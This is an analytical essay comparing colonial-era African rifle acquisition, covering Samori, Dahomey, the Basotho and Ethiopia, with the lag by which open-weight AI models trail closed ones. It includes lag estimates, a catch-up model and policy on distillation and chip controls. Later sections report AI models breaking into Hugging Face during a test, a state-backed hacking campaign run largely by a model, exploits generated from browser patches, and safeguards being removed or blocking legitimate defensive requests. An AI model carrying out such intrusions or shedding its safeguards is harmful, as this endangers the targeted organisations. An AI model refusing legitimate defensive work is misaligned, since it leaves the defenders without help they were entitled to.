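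The theory is weaker on supply, because having the money did not guarantee that anyone would sell. In 1880 Ahmadu, the ruler of the Tukulor empire on the upper Niger, negotiated a treaty in which France promised him four field guns and 1,000 rifles, followed by 200 rifles a year. According to Gueye and Boahen's *Initiatives et résistances africaines en Afrique occidentale de 1880 à 1914*, a chapter of UNESCO's history of Africa, the French government never ratified the treaty. French troops were invading within a year. When they attacked his fortress at Kundian in 1889, the garrison fought back with muskets through eight hours of shelling.

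The theory also concerns adoption and not victory. Samori's career shows how far apart the two could be.

### Samori Touré

Samori was born around 1830 among the Dyula, Muslim traders of the West African savanna. According to *Technological Resistance* (Harvey, 2020), a neighbouring ruler's army captured Samori's mother, and he served in that army to win her freedom. There he learned to fight with guns and cavalry. By 1881 he ruled an empire that stretched from the north of present-day Sierra Leone into Ivory Coast.

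Gueye and Boahen estimate that in 1887 Samori had 30,000 to 35,000 infantry and at most 3,000 cavalry. The infantry served in permanent squads of 10 to 20 men, and ten squads formed a larger unit. His soldiers were largely professionals, and he armed them himself. Most other West African armies of the period were part-time, and their men often brought their own weapons. Samori's army was also young, which would be an advantage according to Horowitz's theory.

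#### When he rearmed

Historians disagree about when Samori acquired modern rifles. Gueye and Boahen write that he began buying them through Sierra Leone in 1876 and studied them to see which suited him. They say that from 1885 he replaced his French Chassepots, whose bulky cartridges spoiled in the damp, with the Gras and the Kropatschek. Legassick (1966) writes in *Firearms, Horses and Samorian army Organization 1870–1898* that breech-loaders and repeaters replaced muskets much later, between mid-1891 and mid-1892.

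The later date is more convincing for the army as a whole. Louis-Gustave Binger, a French officer who visited Samori in 1887, saw eighteen men whom Samori called his *tirailleurs*, the French term for light infantry. Only eight of them had a Gras or a Chassepot. Étienne Péroz, another French officer who visited in the 1880s, wrote that Samori's guns had no chance of hitting anything beyond thirty paces. But when Péroz fought Samori in 1891–92, he came under accurate fire at 700 yards. Samori's biographer Yves Person considered both officers unreliable, but their accounts agree here. Samori probably owned some modern rifles from the 1870s or 1880s but took until 1892 to equip a large force with them.

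#### How he paid

Samori paid for his rifles with ivory and with gold from the old mines of Buré. He also sold captives, often for horses. A repeating rifle cost perhaps two to four captives. A horse was worth about sixteen muskets, which helps explain why he relied mainly on infantry.

In May 1890 the British in Sierra Leone signed a treaty that let Samori Touré buy modern weapons for the next three years. Much of his ammunition came from Spandau in Germany. By 1893 he had about 6,000 modern rifles.

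As in Ethiopia, other Africans suffered much of the harm. Harvey quotes an August 1895 report in a Sierra Leone newspaper that Samori's soldiers had stripped bare a belt of land in the British protectorate 30 to 50 miles wide and over 200 miles long. His armies also sold people into slavery, though oral traditions in Mali and Guinea present him as a hero of the resistance.

#### The workshops

Samori went further than Menelik in trying to make his own weapons. Harvey says Samori employed more than 400 blacksmiths and sent gunsmiths to learn at the French arsenal in Saint-Louis, Senegal. Gueye and Boahen write that his smiths could copy Gras and Kropatschek rifles down to the smallest detail. Some of the work was simply making one good gun out of several broken ones.

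The only available figure for the workshops' output is about twelve guns a week. It comes from a blog by Sea Lion Press, a fiction publisher, so it deserves little weight. If it is right, the workshops made roughly 600 guns a year and would have needed ten years to make 6,000. With 400 smiths, that is one gun per man every eight months, so most of the smiths must have spent their time on repairs, ammunition and ordinary ironwork. The workshops could keep an army's rifles in use, but imports probably supplied most of the rifles.

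Cartridges were again a problem. When the French captured one of Samori's powder stores at Tukoro, they found 70,000 cartridges, 80,000 cartridge cases and 300 kilograms of bullets. The loose cases and bullets suggest that his men were refilling cartridges there. The finished cartridges would have given 6,000 rifles fewer than twelve each, although Samori had other stores.

#### Sixteen years of war

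Samori first fought the French in 1882. His brother Kémé-Brema beat them near Bamako on 2 April but lost to a much smaller French force ten days later. In 1885 the French occupied Buré, and Samori sent three armies to surround them and forced them out. He also fought African rivals. In April 1887 he besieged the walled city of Sikasso with 12,000 men and no artillery. He gave up in August 1888, when his own subjects were in revolt. The French had encouraged the revolt and also began supplying repeating rifles to Tieba, the king of Sikasso.

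Samori then rebuilt the army, dividing it into sections and companies and training it in the European way, with some help from deserters from France's African units. He knew that artillery would knock down any wall, so he planned to keep moving, strike by surprise and disappear. His men carried little and could cover 40 to 50 kilometres a day.

On 3 September 1891 Samori beat the French at Dabadugu. The following January Colonel Humbert invaded the centre of his empire with 1,300 picked riflemen and 3,000 porters. Samori met him with 2,500 of his best soldiers, who fought for every position. About 1,000 of them died, while the French lost about 100 men. Humbert took Samori's capital, Bisandugu.

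The French first used the Lebel against Samori that same year. They had brought the Kropatschek to the region in 1885, and by 1892 Samori had it too, but the French had already replaced it. He had closed most of the gap in rifles, and it opened again within months. It is hard to tell how much the Lebel contributed to Humbert's victory, because the French also had artillery and Samori never did.

After 1892 Samori avoided large battles with the French. He burned his own country, moved the population east and conquered a new empire in the interior of Ivory Coast. When a French column under Colonel Combes chased him in 1893, he retreated until the French were exhausted, then sent small groups to harass them on their way home. In 1894 he lost the road to Monrovia, which Gueye and Boahen describe as his last route to modern weapons. Legassick shows that some still reached him from the coasts of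 Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast (now Ghana), but from then on he spent much of his effort finding new suppliers.

Samori drove back a French column in 1895, and his son defeated a British one in 1897. By then the French and British were closing in from both sides. Samori was heading for Liberia when Captain Gouraud surprised his camp on 29 September 1898. The French sent Samori to Gabon, where he died in 1900.

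Samori did nearly everything an adopter needs to do under Horowitz's theory. He found the money, chose his weapons carefully and changed how his army fought. But he had far fewer rifles than Menelik, no artillery and a supply route that his enemies could cut. France also kept sending columns against him, so he would have had to keep winning until France gave up, whereas Menelik needed to win only one decisive campaign.

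### Dahomey

The kingdom of Dahomey, in what is now Benin, had much less time to rearm. France fought King Béhanzin in 1890 over the port of Cotonou, and in October agreed to pay him 20,000 francs a year for its rights there. He used the peace to buy weapons. Between January 1891 and August 1892, according to Gueye and Boahen, German firms at Lomé sold him 1,700 rapid-firing rifles, six Krupp cannon, five machine-guns and 400,000 cartridges. That was about 235 cartridges per rifle, more than twice the ratio in Menelik's documented imports of 1889. Lomé was in a German colony, inside the zone covered by the Brussels Act, which Germany had signed.

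These rifles armed only a small part of the army. foreignlegion.info's *Second Franco-Dahomean War 1892–1894*, an enthusiast's history, counts roughly 2,000 rifles and carbines among 6,000 to 12,000 fighters, most of whom had machetes, short swords or clubs. The firearms came from at least five countries and included the Chassepot, Mauser, Mannlicher, Snider and Winchester. Many of these took different cartridges, so soldiers could not always share ammunition.

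The same site has a story about Captain Battréau of the French Foreign Legion. In October 1892 he shot a Dahomean soldier, picked up the man's Chassepot and recognised it as the one he had carried against the Prussians in 1870. He identified it by its serial number and damage from a Prussian bullet. The story may not be true, but a Chassepot sold off after that war could easily have reached Dahomey.

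Colonel Alfred Dodds invaded Dahomey in September 1892 with over 3,500 men, including legionnaires armed with the Lebel rifle. At Dogba on 19 September, about 3,000 Dahomeans crossed a river unseen and attacked his camp around dawn. They charged repeatedly for three hours and left behind about 130 of their own dead. The French had five killed. Lebel bullets went straight through the palm trees that some of the attackers hid behind.

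Dahomean marksmen in the treetops killed several French officers, so at least some of the king's soldiers could shoot well. But most of the army still relied on surprise attacks and massed charges. Over the whole campaign, about 2,000 Dahomeans died and 3,000 were wounded, while 77 French soldiers died. The Dahomean army also went hungry. Dodds freed Yoruba slaves, who destroyed the crops, and soldiers went home to find food and protect their villages. Béhanzin burned his capital, Abomey, before the French entered it in November 1892. He raised another 2,000 men, but the French captured him in January 1894.

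On Horowitz's theory, Béhanzin could afford modern weapons but could not reorganise his army around them. He bought a small modern arsenal in twenty months, which was too short for retraining the army to use it. Even with better training, 2,000 rifles of many patterns would probably not have stopped Dodds.

### The Basotho Gun War

The Basotho, who live in the mountains of what is now Lesotho, fought a war over their guns. Their king, Moshoeshoe, had accepted British rule in 1868 for protection against the Boers, and in 1871 Britain handed the territory to the Cape Colony. So the Basotho had lost their formal independence before the war, but they could still lose their weapons, much of their land and the power of their chiefs.

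During the 1870s thousands of young Basotho went to work on the diamond fields at Kimberley, where dealers sold guns freely, and many came home with one. This spread firearms much more widely than a royal purchase would have, although most were muzzle-loaders. In 1880 the Cape's prime minister, Gordon Sprigg, ordered the Basotho to hand in their guns under a disarmament law of 1878.

Some chiefs obeyed. Others, led by Lerotholi and Masopha, refused, and fighting began in September 1880. Lerotholi's father, the paramount chief Letsie, stayed officially loyal while his sons fought. Most of the rebels were riflemen who rode hardy ponies and knew the country well. They besieged several government posts and, in October, caught a Cape cavalry force at Qalabani and killed 39 men. The Cape troops had better rifles and relieved the posts, but could not force the rebels out of the mountains.

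The war cost the Cape several million pounds, and Britain would not send regular troops to help. In April 1881 the British High Commissioner, Sir Hercules Robinson, arbitrated a settlement. The Basotho could keep their guns if they registered them and paid a licence fee of one pound a year for each, and the rebels had to pay a fine in cattle. Few people registered their guns, and the Cape could not force them to. In 1884 the Cape gave Basutoland back to Britain, which ruled lightly through the chiefs and kept white settlers from taking the land. Basutoland stayed out of the Union of South Africa, formed in 1910, and became independent as Lesotho in 1966.

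The Basotho succeeded with weapons that were mostly worse than Samori's. They had good defensive country and many mounted men, but their opponent's weakness probably mattered as much. The Cape was a colony of limited means trying to enforce an unpopular law, and it could withdraw because Britain could take over. The Basotho kept their guns and most of their remaining land, but Britain's return left the final say over their country in London.

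### What happened when the frontier moved

Ethiopia kept up with Italy in rifles for forty years after Adwa. In 1935 Italian infantry still carried the 1891 Carcano, and many Ethiopian soldiers had rifles just as good. But by then the strongest armies also depended on aircraft, tanks, lorries, radio and heavy artillery.

Italy invaded again on 3 October 1935. Its dictator, Benito Mussolini, eventually sent around half a million men, including askari, with several hundred aircraft and several hundred light tanks. Emperor Haile Selassie may have mobilised more men, though estimates vary widely. Only a minority of his men had modern training. His army had perhaps 400,000 rifles of many types and ages, about 200 mostly old artillery pieces, and roughly a dozen aircraft with only a few pilots.

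Aircraft were much harder to adopt than rifles. Menelik could trade ivory for a case of Remingtons, and a soldier could learn to use a rifle in weeks. An air force needed fuel, spare parts, mechanics, airfields and years of training, and each aircraft cost far more than a rifle. Ethiopia had almost no industry and little money. Horowitz's theory implies that a country in this position will adopt a technology late or not at all, which fits this case well.

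Restrictions on arms sales made Ethiopia's position worse. In a 1930 treaty, Britain, France and Italy had recognised the emperor's right to import weapons for his own forces. But in the summer of 1935, with war approaching, Britain and France stopped licensing arms exports to either side. Italy made its own weapons, so the ban hurt only Ethiopia. After the invasion, members of the League of Nations, to which Ethiopia and Italy both belonged, lifted the ban on Ethiopia and imposed one on Italy. They did not cut off Italy's oil, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

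Some weapons reached Ethiopia during the war through French and British territory. If the emperor could have bought arms freely from early 1935, he would probably have had more machine-guns, anti-aircraft guns and ammunition, and the war might have lasted longer. But in a few months he could hardly have built an air force that could challenge Italy's, so the restrictions probably did not decide the outcome.

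The Ethiopians won some early fights. In December 1935 Ras Imru's men overran a column of light tanks at the Dembeguina pass by climbing onto them and attacking the crews. Soon afterwards Italian aircraft began dropping and spraying mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs and can linger on the ground. Many of the soldiers it hit were barefoot, and almost none had masks. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned such weapons.

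The gas killed and injured many people and spread terror, but its effects are difficult to separate from those of Italy's overwhelming advantages in artillery, bombing and supply. Gathering a huge army in one place had helped Menelik win in 1896, but in 1936 it gave the bombers an easy target. Haile Selassie lost his last major battle at Maychew on 31 March, and the Italians entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. They held the city until 1941, when British and Ethiopian forces drove them out.

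### How often did it work?

Only one of the six peoples in the table, the Ethiopians, kept full independence. Counting the Basotho, who got terms they could accept, makes two. The northern Māori of 1845–46 are a borderline case, since Heke kept some real power but British rule continued. Counting each war separately and adding the war of 1935–36 gives one clear success in eight.

None of these rates is firm. If the six peoples were a random sample of everyone who resisted an industrial power, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for one success in six would run from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent. Reclassifying a single failure as a success would shift the interval to about 4 to 78 per cent.

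The sample is also not random. People remember Adwa largely because it was unusual. *Africa's Revolutionary Nineteenth Century and the Idea of the 'Scramble'* calls it "a rare African triumph", and Harvey writes that Ethiopia was the only African state to defeat a European conquest completely. Isandlwana and Gate Pā are famous for similar reasons. People are less likely to write books about rulers who bought rifles and lost quickly, so a list of well-known cases probably overstates how well resisters did.

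Wider surveys support this. Gueye and Boahen note that by 1914 Europeans had colonised all of West Africa except Liberia, a republic that black American settlers had founded. Wondji, in *Les résistances à la colonisation française en Afrique noire (1871-1914)*, names four African rulers, including Samori and Béhanzin, who combined war and diplomacy against the French. France eventually took the lands of all four.

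Some omissions bias the list the other way, toward failure. Japan imported Western weapons, learned to make them and became an imperial power itself. Siam stayed independent mostly through diplomacy, and Afghanistan twice made a British occupation too difficult to sustain, although it gave up control of its foreign policy until 1919. Other successes may have left little trace, because a well-armed people could deter an attack.

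Isolating the effect of the rifles is harder still. Ethiopia, Samori and Dahomey all obtained modern rifles in some quantity, and of the three, Ethiopia stayed independent. None of the peoples who fought mainly with muzzle-loaders stayed independent. But a ruler who could buy thousands of rifles usually also had more revenue, more soldiers and a stronger state, any of which would have helped. The attackers differed too. Italy was one of the weaker colonial powers, and its government fell within days of the defeat at Adwa.

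Judging roughly from the evidence, full success was uncommon, probably well under one in three even among resisters who obtained modern weapons. Delay was more common. Samori held out for sixteen years after his first battle with the French. In Ivory Coast, Baulé fighters harassed French troops so persistently that François-Joseph Clozel called off operations after becoming acting governor in November 1902. The French resumed the conquest a few years later.

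## How quickly AI capability reaches those behind the frontier

Menelik's main rifles reached him ten to twenty years after European armies first adopted them, whereas AI capabilities reach those behind the frontier within months.

Most measurements compare closed AI models with open-weight ones. People can use a closed model only through services its developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. American companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest closed models. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi series) and Z.ai (the GLM series).

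### Measuring the lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmark tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time between the two dates.

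Epoch set a fairly lenient standard for "not significantly better". It resampled its benchmark scores at random many times, recalculating the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. On the scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind.

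The average gap in Epoch's data was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so four months looks like a low estimate. Epoch gives two more reasons it may be too low. Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that the private results may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

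In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison limited to hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

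AISI warned that this result did not show whether open models would soon match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances in hacking ability. On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real vulnerabilities in a component of the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had all of this capability.

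Some writers still give an older range of six months to a year. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites it from a 2025 piece by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of its work on the subject, describes their August 2025 piece as being about models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards. If this is the piece Zhang means, the range measures how long a frontier capability takes to reach a home computer. The best open-weight models are far too large to run on one, so it is unsurprising that they appeared sooner.

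The table compares these estimates with two others, from October 2025 and September 2026.

| Estimate | Models behind the frontier | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on consumer graphics cards | General performance | A year or less |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | Many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models of early 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
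| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |

Two newer estimates differ. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking and placed the newer GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

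A developer's choice of tests can make the lag seem to disappear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities. On Barry's broader index, it was still more than half a year behind the frontier.

The best open-weight models probably trail the best public closed models by three to seven months, with hacking ability towards the upper end of that range. They probably trail the best models inside the closed companies by more.

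### Why the lag can stay the same while the gap grows

A short lag can go with a large gap in capability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another broad index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the leading closed model at the time scored 60.

An equation in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper about agreements to pause AI development, helps explain this. Let F be the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The follower improves through its own research, at a rate a, and by learning from the leader:

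dF_B/dt = a + δ(F − F_B)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so it gains faster. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its computing power and capability grow.

In the simplest case, the leader improves at a steady rate g and the follower does no research of its own. The gap, G = F − F_B, then changes at the rate

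dG/dt = g − δG

The gap grows when it is small, because the leader advances faster than the follower copies, and shrinks when it is large, because copying then outpaces the leader. It therefore settles at G = g/δ. The leader covers that distance in G/g months, so the follower lags by 1/δ months.

If δ is 0.25 a month and the leader gains 2 index points a month, the gap settles at 8 points and the lag at four months. If the leader then starts gaining 4 points a month, the gap eventually doubles to 16 points, but the lag returns to four months. So a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the leader's advantage becomes much larger.

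These numbers match Epoch's averages of 8 points and four months, but the match doesn't show that δ is 0.25. OpenAI's progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was closer to 1 point a month. At that rate, a steady 8-point gap would mean a δ of 0.125 and a lag of eight months.

The follower's own research makes the lag shorter but less stable. The gap settles at (g − a)/δ, where g is the speed of the leader's progress and a is the speed of the follower's own research, so the lag is (1 − a/g)/δ. If a is half of g and δ is 0.25, the lag is two months. If the leader then doubles its speed and the follower's research does not speed up, the lag rises to three months. The lag stays constant only if the follower's research speeds up in proportion to the leader's progress.

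Gan also calculates how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes and must do the rest through its own research. In his main scenario the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up. To fit these figures, δ must be about 0.106 a month, and learning from the leader must provide 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The six and twelve months are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81 per cent is based on judgement rather than measurement.

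The model is still useful for comparing ways to slow a follower down. Halving δ raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. If both sides pause while their computing power keeps growing, the gap stays the same, but a follower that secretly restarts after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that restarts after two years needs 5.7.

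### How capability reaches the follower

In Gan's model, δ combines several different ways of learning from the leader.

Published weights give a follower a complete working model, but not the training data, the developer's experience or the hardware needed to build the next one. Nobody can recall the weights after release, so a country that downloads them keeps the capability whatever the developer or its government does later. But the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

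**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower can send a closed model a huge number of questions and train its own model to give similar answers. The follower's model learns to copy the closed model on those questions but may not gain its other abilities, especially in areas where the closed model refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at the hardest hacking tasks. This is plausible, because a closed model with working safeguards would rarely produce examples of such attacks to learn from. But nobody outside Moonshot, K3's developer, knows how much distillation the company used, and several Chinese developers deny relying on it.

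**Published research** spreads ideas for designing and training models. A follower still needs data, engineers and **compute**, the hardware and running time needed to train or operate AI models, but it may need much less compute than the leader did. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, and K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, but even with a large error, K2.5 would have used much less. Published methods probably account for some of the difference, along with distillation and Moonshot's own research.

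**Staff who change employer** bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Samori gained something similar when he sent gunsmiths to learn at a French arsenal. New staff cannot bring their former employer's data centres, and without enough compute they may be unable to use much of what they know. There seems to be no good estimate of how much staff movement shortens the lag.

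**Paid access** lets a follower use the frontier model itself, so the lag in use can be close to zero. But the developer keeps the model, so it can monitor the work, refuse requests or cut off the service. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had requests refused in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. According to @IT, Hugging Face asked closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, and it used a GLM model instead.

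**Chips** let a follower train and run its own models. A company can buy them, smuggle them or rent time on them in another country's data centre. Rented chips work as well as owned ones but leave the user dependent on the provider and its government. Smuggled chips may come without technical support. In either case, the follower still needs the software, data and skill to train a strong model.

### Limits on chips and models

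The United States has tried to restrict several of these channels. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on how data centres elsewhere in Asia rent computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek was switching to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, which meant rewriting software built for Nvidia's. Developers of closed models had also made distillation harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable for training a copy.

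Tom's Hardware suggested that these measures could extend the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. That is possible, but Raschka's figure from about a week later, 93 days, does not yet show such an increase. Chip controls may affect models in training long before they affect those already available to download.

Governments can also cut off paid access to AI models, whereas Menelik's suppliers could not disable the rifles he already owned, though they could refuse to sell him cartridges. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. By late November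 Anthropic again offered the leading public model.

Open weights are harder to control. In July the White House threatened sanctions over distillation and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. The White House also set up a voluntary review of the hacking risks of some closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the review does not yet cover open models.

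The most advanced chips are much easier to embargo than rifles were in Menelik's time, because only a few companies can make them. But published model weights are harder to control than rifles, since anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost.

### Turning a model into usable power

Anyone who downloads an AI model still needs compute to run it, much as anyone with a breech-loader needed cartridges, and every use consumes more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so a user would need at least eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Few organisations own that much hardware, though many could rent it.

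Renting a model can be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so almost anyone could afford a few attempts. Serving a whole government or economy takes far more computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski say that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power, and the cost of training a leading model grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year. They conclude that smaller states can realistically aim to run models under their own control, but not to train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

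Users also need skill. In 2025 a Chinese state-backed group built a system around one of Anthropic's models and used it against about thirty organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Most of the group's tools were ordinary, and its advantage came from combining them with the model and running many attacks at once. The model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. Only a few attacks succeeded.

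Integration, which means fitting a model into an organisation's existing work, may take longest. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its software has to test the repair and install it without interrupting care, while an attacker only has to get in once. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. The model was probably half a year behind the frontier, but the outcome of such an attack depends on the gap between the AI that the attacker and the target actually use, and many targets use no AI in their defence.

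Finally, anyone who runs a model has to protect the computers it runs on, limit what it can access and watch for misuse. With a closed model, the developer does some of this work. AISI found that the safeguards in the open models it tested barely hindered misuse, and users can often remove such safeguards.

### Who does a delayed release hold back?

If conversion takes defenders longer than attackers, it seems sensible to let defenders have a new model first. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to ask when this helps. While a developer withholds its model, well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, by distillation, theft or using a rival's model, for example. The chance that someone has found one after t years is

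1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes and 1/λ is its average wait.

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, which means average waits for a substitute of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Immediate publication would have given both the model for certain, raising the attacker's chance of access by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. In this example, withholding the model reduces defenders' access more than it reduces the strongest attackers' access.

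This is not enough to justify publication. Less capable attackers, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute themselves, would gain nearly the full 100 points. Published weights also cannot be withdrawn. Commey compares controlled access, a head start for defenders and two kinds of open release, and finds that each is best under some set of numbers.

The model makes four main assumptions:

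- The developer keeps to the release plan it announces.
- Each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, independently of the other.
- Access is all or nothing, so a partial substitute does not count.
- The value of a policy is its expected benefits minus harms over time, with later ones counting for less, minus a one-time cost for consequences that nobody can reverse.

The second assumption is the hardest to accept, because attackers and defenders can download weights on the same day Moonshot or Z.ai publishes them, so their waits are closely linked. If a comparable open model appears within three to seven months, both groups also wait much less than in Commey's baseline. The difference between the two groups then depends mostly on how fast each can put the model to use, which Commey allows for in an extension that adds a delay between release and effective use.

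A head start helps only if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's 0.95 for attackers and a six-month head start, defenders who need three months on average succeed 74 per cent of the time. Those who need a year succeed only 32 per cent of the time.

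Z.ai tried something like this in August 2026, when it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before publishing the weights. By mid-October, Epoch was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model in hacking. If the head start lasted two months, the same formula gives the faster defenders a 45 per cent chance of being ready in time and the slower ones 14 per cent.

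## What Adwa does and does not show about AI risk

People who trail in AI are much closer to the frontier than Menelik ever was, which makes his victory look like a reason for optimism. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever leads in a powerful technology rarely keeps a monopoly on it.
2. The leader's rivals have reasons to arm the weaker side.
3. A weaker side with good-enough tools and some local advantages can defend itself.
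4. Therefore no single actor is likely to dominate the world through AI.

The claim about monopolies has the most evidence, from both rifles and AI models. But the measured lags cover only publicly available models, and a company could keep a much stronger model for its own research without outsiders knowing.

Rivals arm the weaker side only while it suits them, as France's change of policy at Djibouti shows. Chinese companies could likewise stop publishing their models, and the ones already published would soon be out of date.

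The premise about good-enough tools is the weakest. Most resisters who obtained guns still lost their independence, and the Ethiopians won at Adwa with a large advantage in numbers. Countries that trail in AI may not have that advantage. AI systems can be copied, so the number a country can run depends largely on its compute. The leader will usually have more compute, and would then have more AI systems as well as better ones.

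Even if the conclusion is true, it is less comforting than it sounds. No single empire dominated Africa, but most Africans still lost their independence when several European states divided the continent among themselves.

How far the argument applies to AI depends on who is trying to catch up with whom. Ethiopia could stand for states and companies that trail a leader in AI, for defenders against people who misuse AI, or for humanity facing AI systems with aims of their own.

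### States and companies that trail the leader

Adwa fits this case best, because both sides are human organisations competing for the same tools. The 2026 essay in African Arguments applies Menelik's methods to present-day Africa. It distinguishes rallying people behind a goal from breaking the goal into technical tasks and completing them. It says Menelik could do both, while Samori and the rulers of Dahomey could only rally people. This is unfair to Samori, who had workshops and retrained his army.

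One of the essay's modern examples is cobalt, a metal used in batteries. The Democratic Republic of Congo supplies about 70 per cent of world demand, but African countries refine less than 5 per cent of their minerals at home. Congo halted cobalt exports in February 2025 and resumed them in October with quotas of roughly half its earlier output. The essay praises the ambition but says refineries, electricity and skilled workers lagged far behind it.

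Another example is Worldcoin, a digital identity project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It collected iris scans from over 350,000 Kenyans in exchange for tokens worth about $55 each, and sent the scans to Germany without a data protection assessment. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the company to delete the data. The essay concludes that African states need their own auditors and technical experts, and compares this with Menelik's choice of Alfred Ilg, an engineer from a country with no colonial ambitions in Africa.

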